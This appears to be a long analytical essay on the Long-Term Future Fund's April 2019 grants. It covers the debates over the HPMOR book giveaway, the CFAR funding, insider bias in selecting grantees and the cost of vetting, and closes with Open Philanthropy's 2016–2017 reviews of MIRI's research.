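Ben Pace, who worked with Habryka on the online forum LessWrong, addressed the point about reasoning skills. He was hardly neutral, since Habryka acknowledged on the Fund's August 2019 page that they had drafted the explanations together in both rounds. Pace argued that some people think far more clearly than a typical medalist. His example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom politicians and the founders of AI companies consult because, in Pace's view, he did excellent work on important problems. Pace had known many students at Oxford who could calculate well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. He thought the books were among the safest bets of all the grants in the round.

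Another commenter, Jan, did not want anyone to recruit olympiad competitors. He preferred that they learn to think well and independently, and he did not mind if some of them concluded that the movement had major flaws. Habryka agreed. He cared much less about membership than about helping people think about the long-term future, and he thought it would be wrong to try to persuade school students to join.

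The record only partly supports this answer. The application had offered to include a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality with the books. Yagudin told Morgan that he also worried the novel was too remote from effective altruism, and that he hoped the leaflet and the summer programmes would make up for it. That August, Habryka described SPARC and ESPR as introducing school students to the movement's core ideas. Nobody planned to press teenagers to join anything, but the managers did hope that some readers would get involved in the movement. It was fair of Morgan to ask whether something cheaper would work as well.

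Yagudin replied that he did not think the organisers would accept any of the cheaper books Morgan had suggested as prizes. He thought they had agreed to this novel largely because they had read it. Habryka thought the cheaper books would look like advocacy.

Readers also suggested giving out the cheaper booklet of the first 17 chapters that CFAR used at its workshops, since a competitor might not welcome two kilograms of unsolicited hardbacks. Habryka called it a close decision. He guessed that a good first impression on a top competitor was worth more than $50, and that the full set cost about $30 more than the booklet. He had lent his own printed set to at least five people, and thought perhaps one of them would have read the book if given only a link or the opening chapters. The booklets he gave away had been less successful.

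Morgan had asked for comparisons like these, and Habryka's original explanation contained none. A handful of borrowed copies is weak evidence, but an outsider can assess it.

Yagudin explained that there was no other $28,000 for the grant to displace, and he blamed his own wording for the confusion. His group had promised the organisers nothing and had only asked whether they would like the books if a sponsor came forward.

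On the risk to donors, Habryka pointed out that the fund's page listed reasons not to donate, the first of which concerned early-stage projects. He admitted that early-stage projects are not necessarily risky and offered to propose clearer wording to his colleagues. The notice helps donors who study the fund's page, but not newcomers who follow the general recommendation and never read that far. Morgan was therefore right about disclosure, though better wording in the movement's introduction would have solved the problem without cancelling any grant. Morgan thanked Habryka and promised to answer the next week, but the exchange ends there.

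### The risk to the movement's reputation

Several readers who did not share Morgan's view of evidence still thought Habryka had underestimated the risks. One expected the project to significantly damage the movement's reputation and thought it belonged with the EA Meta Fund, which pays for work that builds the movement. Habryka asked what kind of damage the reader expected, since the organisers liked the book.

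Someone with milder concerns answered that some people think the novel is badly written, and others are put off by fan fiction or the novel's many references to other fandoms. Competitors who reacted that way might think less of the movement too, so the result would depend on how many liked the book, disliked it or did not care. Habryka replied that the novel was already fairly well known among competitors and that the books would carry no prominent link to effective altruism. Some recipients might come to dislike CFAR, but he thought CFAR would gain much more from a few enthusiasts.

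Another commenter did not mind the giveaway but objected to announcing it, arguing that this could be very bad publicity and that the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. Asked why, the commenter said only, "I've seen it happen." This objection conflicts with Morgan's, which was that the fund should show strangers more of its reasons.

Near the end of the thread, commenters discussed how much it should matter that a grant looks absurd from outside. One thought that people should check their private reasons with particular care when a grant looks strange, though this commenter believed the reasons for the book were strong. Another replied that strangeness predicts very little about a project's value, yet has more influence than anything else on whether the movement's large funders will pay for it. In response, a commenter said that a sense of strangeness protects people from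 cults and manipulators when they cannot say exactly what is wrong. The commenter added that the movement's institutions were trying to win respect in universities and elsewhere, and that looking odd could undermine this even when an odd project was worthwhile.

None of the participants had information about how competitors or outsiders would react. The organisers' willingness to hand out the novel was better evidence of how competitors would react than anyone's guess. It was not evidence of how donors would react to the announcement, and Morgan's comment suggests that some reacted badly.

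Habryka did not think it mattered much which fund paid. He expected the two funds to overlap, because work on the distant future often begins by bringing people in. He preferred to have several independent groups review the same applications, as long as they told each other about possible harms, because he thought a single group would miss too many good projects.

### A year after burnout

The committee also recommended $20,000 for a former CFAR instructor who had left after about two years, partly because of burnout. The applicant wanted a year to think about rationality and test new projects, including work with organisations to prevent burnout among their staff. Habryka supported the grant mainly because CFAR had never had enough money to pay its employees well, so they could not save enough to recover after leaving. He did not know the applicant well enough to judge the quality of the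 work, but several people he trusted had praised it. He hoped the applicant would publish writing on the subject, and said he was unlikely to support a renewal without an exciting new project.

One commenter, who had praised the round as a whole and saw nothing wrong with the novel, was more sceptical of this grant. The commenter thought it made sense to try out newcomers on thin evidence, but that there should be much more evidence after two years in the field. CFAR itself offered several of the proposed activities, and the application did not explain why a former employee would do them better. Others were personal goals that the commenter would not expect the fund to pay for.

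A second reader accepted that people who burn out should have support, but doubted that a fund for the long-term future should provide it. The doubt was fair, because Habryka's strongest argument was about how employers should treat their staff, and it applied whatever the person did next. A third reader suggested that the movement might insure its members against burnout. Many members keep savings they will never use, and with a common safety net they could donate some of that money sooner. But the reader recognized that a guarantee might attract people who did little in return.

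### CFAR and the Moscow community space

The $150,000 grant to CFAR was the largest of the round. Habryka credited its introductory workshops with making some people much better at their work, drawing passive members of the movement into closer contact with people working on existential risk, and spreading good habits of argument. One such habit was "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

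He was much less confident about CFAR's future. Most of the early staff had left, and he expected organisations to get a lot worse when that happens. The current staff seemed bored with the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best ways to have an effect, and he thought they cared less than their predecessors about finding out what is true. CFAR was also struggling to attract talented people. He had written that the executive director, Anna Salamon, seemed much less involved in setting CFAR's direction, but he added a note that after talking to her he was no longer sure.

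The fund acted quickly because CFAR was short of cash. CFAR had not held its usual autumn fundraiser in 2018. It had made serious mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up, and thought it wrong to ask for donations before investigating those mistakes. Habryka feared that without a grant CFAR would have to dismiss a large part of its staff. He meant the money to last until the next round, by which time he would know more.

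Readers questioned the terms of the CFAR grant more than the choice of recipient. One said that if CFAR needed grants like this to survive, the fund should insist on a smaller staff. Another asked whether a smaller grant would push CFAR to rely on its workshop fees. Habryka answered that outsiders often misjudge what an organisation can change, and that conditions encourage it to do the minimum and be less open. He preferred to give money without conditions and say what would persuade him to give more. A third reader did not want CFAR to depend on fees at all, since its greatest value might come from free workshop places for influential AI researchers with no interest in the movement.

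CFAR's case differs from the novel's because Habryka published a good deal of evidence, much of it unfavourable. A sceptical donor could have used Habryka's explanation to argue against the grant. The donor still had to take on trust Habryka's belief that whatever had made the workshops valuable had survived the departures.

Kocherga, a community space in Moscow, was to receive $50,000. It is an "anti-café", where customers pay for their time instead of drinks, and its rationality events drew about 100 people a week. Habryka described it as financially self-sustaining, which is hard to reconcile with the application, since the applicants needed help with current expenses until the space became profitable. The money would also let them hire two people and improve their workshops.

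No commenter attacked the Kocherga grant, so the published doubts came from Habryka himself. He thought closer ties to effective altruism might weaken the group's emphasis on careful thinking. He knew of no major ideas or unusually talented people who had come out of it, though he suspected that the language barrier kept him from hearing about them. The EA Meta Fund had turned the project down. In August he defended the grant by saying that Kocherga was the only promising project of its kind in Russia. He explained that for many of his grants, he was choosing among the few projects in a field he considered important, and he required them to meet only a moderate standard of quality.

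### Two grants that CEA did not make

CEA paid all of the April recommendations except those for the novel and the former instructor. The Long-Term Future Fund's page for the round lists both as not approved, but CEA never rejected the novel, because a private donor funded it first. The instructor's application failed the legal requirements. The committee recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application then funded it.

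Critics could therefore claim only partial success. CEA did not rule on the evidence for either project, although its ruling on the revised burnout grant was similar to the objection that this was the wrong fund. The fund's donors did not pay for either project, but both went ahead with other funding.

One commenter, who had at least skimmed all of the more than 180 comments then posted, counted the grants about which several people had raised concerns that nobody had resolved. There were four, worth $138,000 together, or 15% of the recommended total:

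- the novel, at $28,000;
- two people without a specific, concrete project, at $40,000 together, evidently the former instructor and a researcher in another field;
- the forecasting website Metaculus, at $70,000, where some thought an investment in return for shares would suit better than a gift.

The commenter admired the round on the whole and was not judging what these grants were worth. Without them and the grants to MIRI, CFAR and Ought, the round still had 16 grants, totaling $535,150, that the commenter thought ordinary donors and large foundations would have missed. The count is rough. CFAR is absent although more than one reader had questioned its grant, perhaps because Habryka had answered them at length. Fewer readers can judge category theory than a Harry Potter novel, which may explain why none of the grants to individuals for alignment research is on the list, even though some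 of their explanations were among the shortest.

### Trust in the managers or evidence for strangers

Habryka and Morgan disagreed more about whom an explanation has to convince than about the novel. Habryka thought a grantmaker should fund whatever seems most effective, even if its reasons are hard to convey, and then explain as much as possible and look for counterarguments. He expected his explanation of the book grant to make sense to people who had worked on building the movement, and accepted that it might not convince a complete outsider. For some grants he could have offered arguments that were easier to defend in public, but he published the ones that had persuaded him so that donors could decide whether to give to a fund that reasoned this way.

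Morgan first demanded evidence that a grant was among the best possible uses of the money, a standard that would have ruled out almost all of the committee's grants to individuals. Nobody can show beforehand that a year of one person's mathematics will do more good than the next best use of $30,000, and a proper trial of whether a novel changes teenagers' careers would take years and probably cost more than the books. Morgan later asked only for strong reasoning that dealt with the obvious alternatives. That request was reasonable, and Habryka met much of it once asked.

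Trust in a manager can replace evidence about each grant only if donors eventually learn how the grants turned out. The commenter who counted the contested grants called follow-up reports the one helpful, concrete suggestion in the thread. Habryka told another reader who asked about them that he would like the fund to do them, but that nobody on the committee had the time. He planned to look closely at grantees' earlier work when they applied for more money, and he expected many to reapply. That would cover a researcher who needed a second year of funding, but not a one-time grant such as the one for handing out novels in Kyiv.

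## The objection that grants went to people the managers' network knew

In April 2019, Habryka gave lack of time to assess applicants as one reason for rejecting sound plans. He added in brackets that this was probably why the grants leaned towards people the committee had dealt with before. Readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's post responded to this admission.

One reader found the practice understandable but unfortunate, and wanted a fund where "happening to live near or otherwise know a grantmaker" was not a key part of getting a grant. Another thought CEA should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet strangers, since vetting them was a basic requirement of the job. If the managers could not find the time, this reader suggested, they could judge proposals blind, on the quality of the plan alone. Or they could ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers and past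 achievements by a fixed scheme, more or less anonymously. Private donors may help anyone they like, but the fund collected money from the public and invited anyone to apply.

The commenter who doubted the grant to the former CFAR instructor made a harsher complaint. They thought organisations had a history of setting a lower bar for members of the San Francisco Bay Area community and giving them essentially sinecures (paid positions with few duties). The commenter gave no other examples.

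Another reader worried that if it helps to know a grantmaker, people have a reason to live in expensive cities, even to do research they could do anywhere. But this reader also saw why a manager might rely on personal contacts. Assessing applications is tiring, while getting to know people at parties takes almost no effort, and a manager who reuses that knowledge can make more grants.

### How an applicant became known

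Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees whose grants he had explained. (The post contains 15 such explanations, not 14.) He said it mattered more whether somebody he trusted could vouch for the applicant, or whether the applicant had shown good judgement in public discussions on the movement's forums.

One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs his own grant programme. Habryka had exchanged emails with Cowen only once, around 2015, but gave the referral some weight because of Cowen's public writing. He gave it less weight than he might have because he did not know how freely Cowen recommended people.

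Alex Turner became known mainly through his writing. He had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked readers what to study next, and published his ideas early enough for others to criticise them. Habryka wanted many more people to enter the field in this way. He did not examine another grant, for a $27,000 forecasting project, in detail because two other funders, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and BERI, had already done so, and the applicant had come to the fund only after administrative trouble with other grantmakers.

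He also denied choosing people he met at parties, which he found exhausting and mostly avoided. He knew people because he had worked with them, and he considered a few hours solving a problem with someone better evidence of competence than an interview, where the applicant is trying to impress. He added that, for the same reason, work tests predict job performance much better than interviews do. This supports the critics' proposal for a fixed scheme, since a committee can give a short work test to a stranger as easily as to a friend.

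The figure of 6 in 14 can't show whether there was a skew, because it leaves out rejected applicants. Suppose 100 people applied and the committee funded 23, of whom 10 were strangers. If 43 of the applicants were strangers, strangers and acquaintances each had about a 23% chance. If 80 were strangers, they had a 13% chance and the acquaintances a 65% chance. Even a gap that large might be fair if the acquaintances were better qualified. Habryka also mentioned that the large majority of applicants had at least an indirect connection to someone on the committee, which suggests that few complete outsiders applied.

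None of the five people funded for alignment work that April was a complete stranger. Zhu talked regularly with Srinivasan, Kunapuli and Girardo. Turner had a public record, and Lummis had received a grant in the previous round. Habryka felt less confident about the Lummis grant than about any other he recommended that April. He did not know Lummis well and lacked time to look into the favourable reviews Lummis had received, but he accepted a lighter check because the grant was small and unlikely to do harm.

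The committee was meant to make up for the limits of any one person's network. A reader believed that at least three of its members lived in the Bay Area and suggested spreading them out. Habryka answered that CEA had chosen the members for their non-overlapping networks, and that only he lived in the Bay Area full time. Fallshaw was in Australia, Toner was in Washington, and Zhu had no fixed home. Habryka said Wage was in New York, but a reader pointed out that Wage lived mainly in Hong Kong. However, CEA had also looked for people who were already respected in the movement, so the five members may still have heard about the same newcomers despite being spread over three continents.

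### The case for funding people already known

Habryka made the most direct argument for preferring insiders when he explained the $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left a research group and was looking for a new position. He borrowed the startup investor Y Combinator's advice to founders that it is easier to move somebody who has already earned trust than to find somebody new. He wrote that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and prove trustworthy. Low salaries had also left people like McCaslin with few savings, so without a grant they would have to take whatever work paid soonest.

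He had read only a little of McCaslin's research and said that it was not the reason for the grant, but that he would spend much more time on her output if she applied again in six months for solo research. So an insider could get a first grant mostly on reputation, while an outsider had to pass the stricter review at the start. This may be efficient for the movement as a whole, because the information about insiders already exists, but a capable outsider has to wait several years, and some will build a career elsewhere in the meantime.

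Managers can also hear bad reports through their networks, and applicants may never learn of these reports or get the chance to answer them. ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, asked in the thread why the fund had turned it down. Habryka doubted the importance of its work, but he also mentioned relatively bad experiences with parts of its team and similar concerns he had heard from others. ALLFED's reply shows that it had not known this. It asked for details in private and wondered whether the communication styles of some neurodivergent colleagues had caused the trouble.

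Blind review would remove the advantages of being known to the managers and the influence of hearsay, but it would suit few of these grants. Eli Tyre received $30,000 to support whatever useful small projects he found, and McCaslin planned to spend the first weeks generating research ideas. A reviewer who did not know the applicants' identities would have had almost nothing to judge. Alignment proposals were more definite, but a year of mathematical research rarely goes as planned, and a funder is largely betting on the researcher. Critics also suggested asking every applicant for the same evidence of past work, which would still give managers information about the researcher and let applicants they don't know supply it.

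### Three ties the managers disclosed

The first concerned Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research with John Salvatier, who studied how experts pass on their skills. Habryka hesitated because he was the main person behind the recommendation, lived in the same group house as Flexman, and had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could verify. He went ahead because he thought Flexman could become a strong researcher across many subjects, and because Salvatier strongly recommended him. Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka preferred to pay Flexman directly so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration did not suit him.

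A reader complained that this explained very little and asked what Flexman had done before. Habryka then mentioned that Flexman had run a small hedge fund at a profit, done research at Brown University and for another organisation, and scored well in forecasting tournaments. An outsider could verify some of this, and that evidence belonged in the original explanation, especially as its writer lived with Flexman.

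Managers were supposed to abstain from scoring in such cases, but Habryka did not mention whether he did so for Flexman. As the grant's chief advocate, he would have influenced the outcome either way, especially under the individual allocations that the committee ended up using. Disclosure let donors discount his opinion, but no other manager publicly endorsed the case for the grant.

Anand Srinivasan had co-founded a business software company with Zhu and led its team of six engineers for two years. Zhu mentioned this as a qualification and did not call it a conflict, but it was both. Working together for two years gave Zhu far better evidence about Srinivasan than any interview could, but also a reason to be loyal to him. Zhu said he supported the grant because the research was promising and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He gave nearly the same reasons for Kunapuli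 and Girardo, and named another supporter, a researcher at MIRI, only for Girardo. MIRI would assess the three only after the fund had committed the money.

In a note added to his explanation of the CFAR grant, Habryka disclosed that LessWrong, which he ran, received administrative support from CFAR, and that he was therefore technically its employee. He wrote that LessWrong raised its own money and hired its own staff, and that he felt no pressure to go easy on CFAR, though he was slightly more reluctant to criticize individuals harshly because he worked one floor away from CFAR's offices. His published criticism was severe, which supports his claim that he felt no pressure. Even so, a donor could fairly ask what would have happened to the support LessWrong relied on if CFAR had received no grant.

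Donors asked about conflicts of interest in a survey that EA Funds ran in 2020. In February of that year, Habryka (2020) published a draft policy in *Request for Feedback* to supplement CEA's general rules, which covered a narrower range of conflicts. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, EA Funds planned stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances. The report also has notes on who stood aside. Adam Gleave took no part in the discussion or vote on $75,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a doctoral student, and Asya Bergal stood aside in the same way from an equal grant to AI Impacts, which employed her as a contractor. If the managers had published such notes in April 2019, donors would have known how the committee handled any conflicts over the grants to Flexman, Srinivasan and CFAR.

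### What it would have cost to vet strangers

Habryka's main defense of the skew was that avoiding it would take too much time. He estimated that a manager needed at least 5 and often 10 extra hours to contact, interview, collect references for and study the case of an applicant known only from the application form. He expected the average grant made without this work to do more harm than good. He estimated the extra work for the whole round at 250 to 500 hours, which would have occupied two or three of the five managers full time for the month of review. The round already took about 80 hours of the committee's time.

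He started from 100 applications, which would take 500 to 1,000 hours at 5 to 10 hours per applicant. His total instead fits about 50 applicants, the number he thought would remain after the committee had removed the weakest. It also overstates the work by assuming that all 50 were strangers, when the committee had connections to most applicants.

The table shows the cost of this time at an assumed $50 an hour and at the $85 an hour a reader derived from Habryka's estimate of CEA's staff costs. The percentages are shares of the $923,150 the committee recommended.

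| Applicants vetted | Extra hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $85 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250–500 | $12,500–$25,000 (1.4–2.7%) | $21,250–$42,500 (2.3–4.6%) |
| 100 | 500–1,000 | $25,000–$50,000 (2.7–5.4%) | $42,500–$85,000 (4.6–9.2%) |

For 50 applicants at $50 an hour, the work would cost less than one typical $30,000 alignment grant. It would pay for itself if it led the committee to replace a single worthless grant of that size with a good one. The cost for each of the 23 recommendations would be between $540 and $1,090, well below the $2,000 Habryka thought CEA spent handling a grant.

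Habryka replied that money could not easily buy the hours, because few people had a record of good judgement in this field and nearly all of them had other full-time jobs, often running organisations. He expected the quality of decisions to fall drastically if CEA required managers to have a free month. His critic replied that two people working full time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million. The critic suggested that if CEA could not find them, it might be paying too little or the community might not value the job enough, and that perhaps EA Funds should not be distributing so much.

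Habryka agreed that the field needed more assessors but did not think a smaller fund would help, because other funders had fewer assessors relative to the money they granted. He roughly estimated that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants of at least $100 million a year, GiveWell about 10 people for $20 million, and BERI perhaps 2 for $5 million. He concluded that the fund could assess its grants more thoroughly, per dollar, than almost any other grantmaker in the movement.

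That holds per person but probably not per hour, because the fund's managers worked part time. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, Habryka's figures imply that Open Philanthropy gave away about $2,500 to $3,300 per hour of its assessors' time, and GiveWell about $1,000. If the committee spent only 80 hours on the April round, it gave away about $11,500 an hour. The managers may have worked longer than that, and they also drew on knowledge from their other jobs, which these hours don't include. Still, the extra 250 to 500 hours would have lowered the figure to between $1,600 and $2,800, close to the rates of the funders Habryka chose for comparison.

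### Paid staff

One commenter proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on staff, including a permanent secretariat. The secretariat would advertise rounds, answer questions, ask applicants for missing information and help write the public explanations. It might also remove plainly unsuitable applications and send the other applicants a few lines of feedback. Five percent of the April recommendations is about $46,000. Five percent of the $1.76 million the fund paid out in 2019 is about $88,000, enough for a full-time employee at the $60,000 salary Habryka had assumed for CEA.

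Habryka had also considered hiring someone part time for background research and interviews. He thought this might well be the right choice, but did not know who would manage the person or whether the benefit would justify the salary. Another reader recalled that people had objected to earlier suggestions of a full-time fund manager because of the overhead and the loss of the varied opinions that several volunteers provide. Hiring an assistant would preserve that variety, since the volunteers would still make the decisions.

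How much an assistant could do depends on the grant. Much of the extra 5 to 10 hours goes to finding referees, calling them and collecting past work, which a careful person can do without special knowledge. For a conference or workshop, that might be nearly all the work. But someone has to judge whether Girardo's category theory is any good, and people who can do that are hard to hire at $50 an hour. Habryka's point about scarce assessors is therefore strongest for conceptual alignment research and much weaker for the rest of the round.

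The fund's first response was to find more volunteers. In 2020, after Zhu had left, it added Gleave and Bergal to increase its capacity to evaluate work on AI safety and strategy. Each completed a one-round trial before joining permanently. Volunteers were still recommending the fund's grants when it answered questions online that December.

### The claim that effective altruism was "vetting-constrained"

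About a month before the April recommendations, an anonymous forum post, *EA is vetting-constrained* (EA person, 2019), described the same difficulty across the whole movement. The author wrote that the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people who could not find work in it, and estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could bring the money and people together. Yet grantmakers mostly funded established groups. The author posted anonymously to avoid endangering projects that might need the same grantmakers' money. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) identified the author as Toon Alfrink.

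Alfrink considered two explanations. Funders might have examined the new organisations and found them too weak, or they might lack the staff to evaluate them and so favour applicants they already trusted. He thought both played a part but stressed the shortage of staff, citing two anecdotes. One funder told a rejected startup that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and so relied more on references. Another startup approached at least four funders, three of whom deferred to the fourth. That funder postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not answered.

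Grantmakers who replied under *EA is vetting-constrained* only partly agreed with the post. A manager of the EA Meta Fund reported that the fund had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. It funded about a quarter of them, rejected about half with reasonable confidence, and investigated many of the borderline rest without changing its view. The manager thought the fund needed to seek out and advise new projects. A year later, it was still receiving only about 12 applications a round.

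A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said that funders had already made the easy grants. The remaining ones took more effort because the case was confusing, the team was unknown or inexperienced, or the plan needed reshaping. The grantmaker suspected that lowering the standard would be bad for the world but could not easily explain why. A third commenter, who was developing a system for reviewing proposals, thought the main constraint was the time of senior experts, whom funders must consult on technical projects, so adding staff at the funders would help less than one might expect. Someone objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team.

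These accounts are compatible because the funds faced different conditions. The Meta Fund had a handful of applications and could look at each. The Long-Term Future Fund had nearly 100, and Habryka rejected some for lack of time, which is the problem Alfrink described. But neither of them counted such cases. We can't tell how common the problem was from two startups out of 10 or 20, and people who were refused a grant tend to blame the funder's lack of time.

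Acceptance rates do not show whether the fund favored people its managers' network knew. The committee recommended about 23% of the April applicants. According to *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, by a former chair, the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, or 16%, and 263 from 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, or 30%. These rates may reflect the strength of the applications, the managers' standard, or how rushed the managers were.

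### The missing data on rejected applicants

A reader asked Habryka to publish the list of applicants who had narrowly missed a grant. He did not want to name anyone without permission, but he suggested that future application forms could ask for it, and he offered public feedback to applicants who requested it in the thread. Only a few did, and people willing to discuss a rejection in public are unlikely to be typical of rejected applicants.

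The fund could have published anonymous counts without asking anyone's permission. For each application, the managers would have needed to record whether they or a trusted referee knew the applicant, how the plan scored before anyone considered the person, how many hours they spent on the application, and the main reason for any rejection. Donors could then have compared the outcomes for strangers and acquaintances whose plans had scored equally well, and seen how many sound plans the committee had turned down for lack of time.

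A small trial would show whether those rejections excluded good researchers. The fund could draw 10 such applicants at random and give each the full 10 hours of vetting, which would cost $5,000 at $50 an hour. If none deserved a grant, the skew did little damage in that round. If 4 did, the committee was probably missing good researchers in every round, and donors would have a strong reason to pay someone to find them.

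## Whether academic reviewers should decide on conceptual alignment research

Many academics can check category theory or a proof about neural networks, and governments rely on panels of such people to distribute much of their research money. The fund could have asked them to judge its alignment proposals. Nobody who commented on the April 2019 recommendations urged it to, so the dispute was framed this way only later. But commenters did want the managers to rely less on acquaintances, and Open Philanthropy had already hired academics in 2016 to review papers by MIRI, whose researchers were to assess three of the April grants.

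The closest thing to a proposal came from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group whose application had failed. Habryka had doubts about its work with policymakers, and said in the comments on the fund's post that he felt confused about that field. Baum replied that someone who understood policy should have judged that part of the application. He suggested "some form of peer review" and offered to review other applicants himself. He also gave an argument against peer review, writing that studies of science funding report that reviewers tend to favour work in their own field, which hurts proposals that cross several fields. Habryka answered that his was only one of five votes, and that he had written the feedback because he had the most time, though others on the committee knew more about policy.

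### What a panel would have made of the April proposals

A public research council usually accepts applications through a university, which employs the applicant and receives the money. A few specialists read each proposal and a panel ranks it against the rest. Reviewers consider the applicant's publications, whether the department can support the work, and whether the plan has stages that could visibly succeed or fail. Some councils set money aside for speculative projects, but most apply these criteria in some form.

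Of the four people who received $30,000 for alignment research that April, only Turner would have had good answers. He was a doctoral student with a supervisor and a worked-out method, and he had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. But part of his plan was to "think deeply" about two topics from MIRI's agenda, and that kind of work is hard to break into stages.

Srinivasan had dropped out of MIT, where he had worked on image classification and on a technique for finding simple structure in complicated data. According to Zhu, the same technique later appeared independently in a top paper at a leading machine learning conference. Kunapuli had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months helping to run an AI hardware startup. Zhu listed the branches of mathematics Girardo knew but mentioned no publications. Many research councils would have rejected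 all three before anyone read the science, because they had no institution to receive the money. A donor could learn very little about the research from such a rejection.

The fund could have used academic reviewers without adopting academia's rules. A professor who has never met the applicant has no friendship to protect and loses nothing by pointing out that a proof is wrong or a result is old. Pointing out old results might have been more useful, because people who read mostly one another's work can praise an idea for years without learning that it isn't new. Biologists have long studied why most mutations do little harm, and computer scientists have long studied which functions a given network can represent. A specialist could perhaps have told Kunapuli or Srinivasan in an hour which of their questions already had answers.

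However, few academics had thought about AI alignment in 2019, and a reviewer who finds the subject fanciful will mark down even a good proposal. Panels are also said to prefer incremental projects. If a panel averages its scores, a proposal that one reader loves and another thinks hopeless will lose to one that both find respectable. Habryka complained of the same effect in the committee's first scoring method, so the problem may be group scoring more than academics.

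Open Philanthropy had already tried reviewers of this kind on MIRI, and published what happened.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI

MIRI had an annual budget of about $2 million and worked mainly on a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. To learn what an additional researcher would contribute, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five best recent papers or results, with some preference for work by newer staff. Limiting the request to recent work also excluded older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

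Four of the five pieces were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi in position 10^100, yet it seems reasonable to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. The fifth piece was about a computer system that can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

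Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's research from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Each of four papers went to one or two of these reviewers and to two of the four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The group then met for a day. Nick Beckstead, who would soon manage the Long-Term Future Fund, led the investigation.

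The academics and the advisors agreed that the work as a whole was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One reviewer, however, was impressed by the paper on self-reasoning systems and thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Another paper received very mixed reviews. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison is directly relevant to the fund's later grants because most of its independent researchers would also work without a supervisor.

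Open Philanthropy used the academics only to judge how much progress MIRI had made. It asked its own advisors, all of whom had an interest in AI safety, whether the research would make AI safer. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and deep learning has produced most of the progress in AI since. So the most damaging judgement of MIRI's programme came from people inside the field, and it would have been the same without the academic reviewers.

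Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2016). It thought its own assessment might be wrong, because few people were clearly qualified to make it. It had struggled to find even one suitable outside reviewer for the paper on self-reasoning systems. It credited MIRI with writing at length about aligning an AI system's values with people's as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. New fields can therefore begin outside journals, though many ideas that lead nowhere begin there too. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

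Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors, and he was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. He might also have favored a style of work that he had taken part in. Anyone who relies on insiders has this problem, because people who spend years becoming competent to judge such research also acquire colleagues and commitments within it.

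### What the reviews could prove

Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that readers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Afterwards, MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable and thought the rest would need a longer conversation. It acknowledged that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of its results might be "inherently difficult to assess from the papers alone".

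The prediction makes a fair point about evidence, though it sounds like an excuse. A bad review counts against a research programme only to the extent that bad programmes get bad reviews more often than good ones do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside reader has a 90% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI has made little progress and a 70% chance if it has made a lot. A reader being unimpressed would then multiply the odds of little progress by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which would move someone who began at 50% to 56%. An enthusiastic reader would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of enthusiasm is 30% if MIRI has made a lot of progress and 10% if it has made little. That would move the same person to 75% in favour of a lot of progress.

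Something close to this happened a year later. In 2016, MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep one of the five results, logical induction, confidential, and no academic had reviewed it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who uses a fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Such a trader's algorithm would have found a pattern that the prices didn't reflect.

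After MIRI published the method, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, and Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it had previously found nobody of similar standing who was comparably excited. Largely because of this review, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the sum it had refused in 2016. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had already made several others in the field.

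On balance, its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It claimed only that there was a more robust case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) emphasised the funder's improved view of MIRI's technical output.

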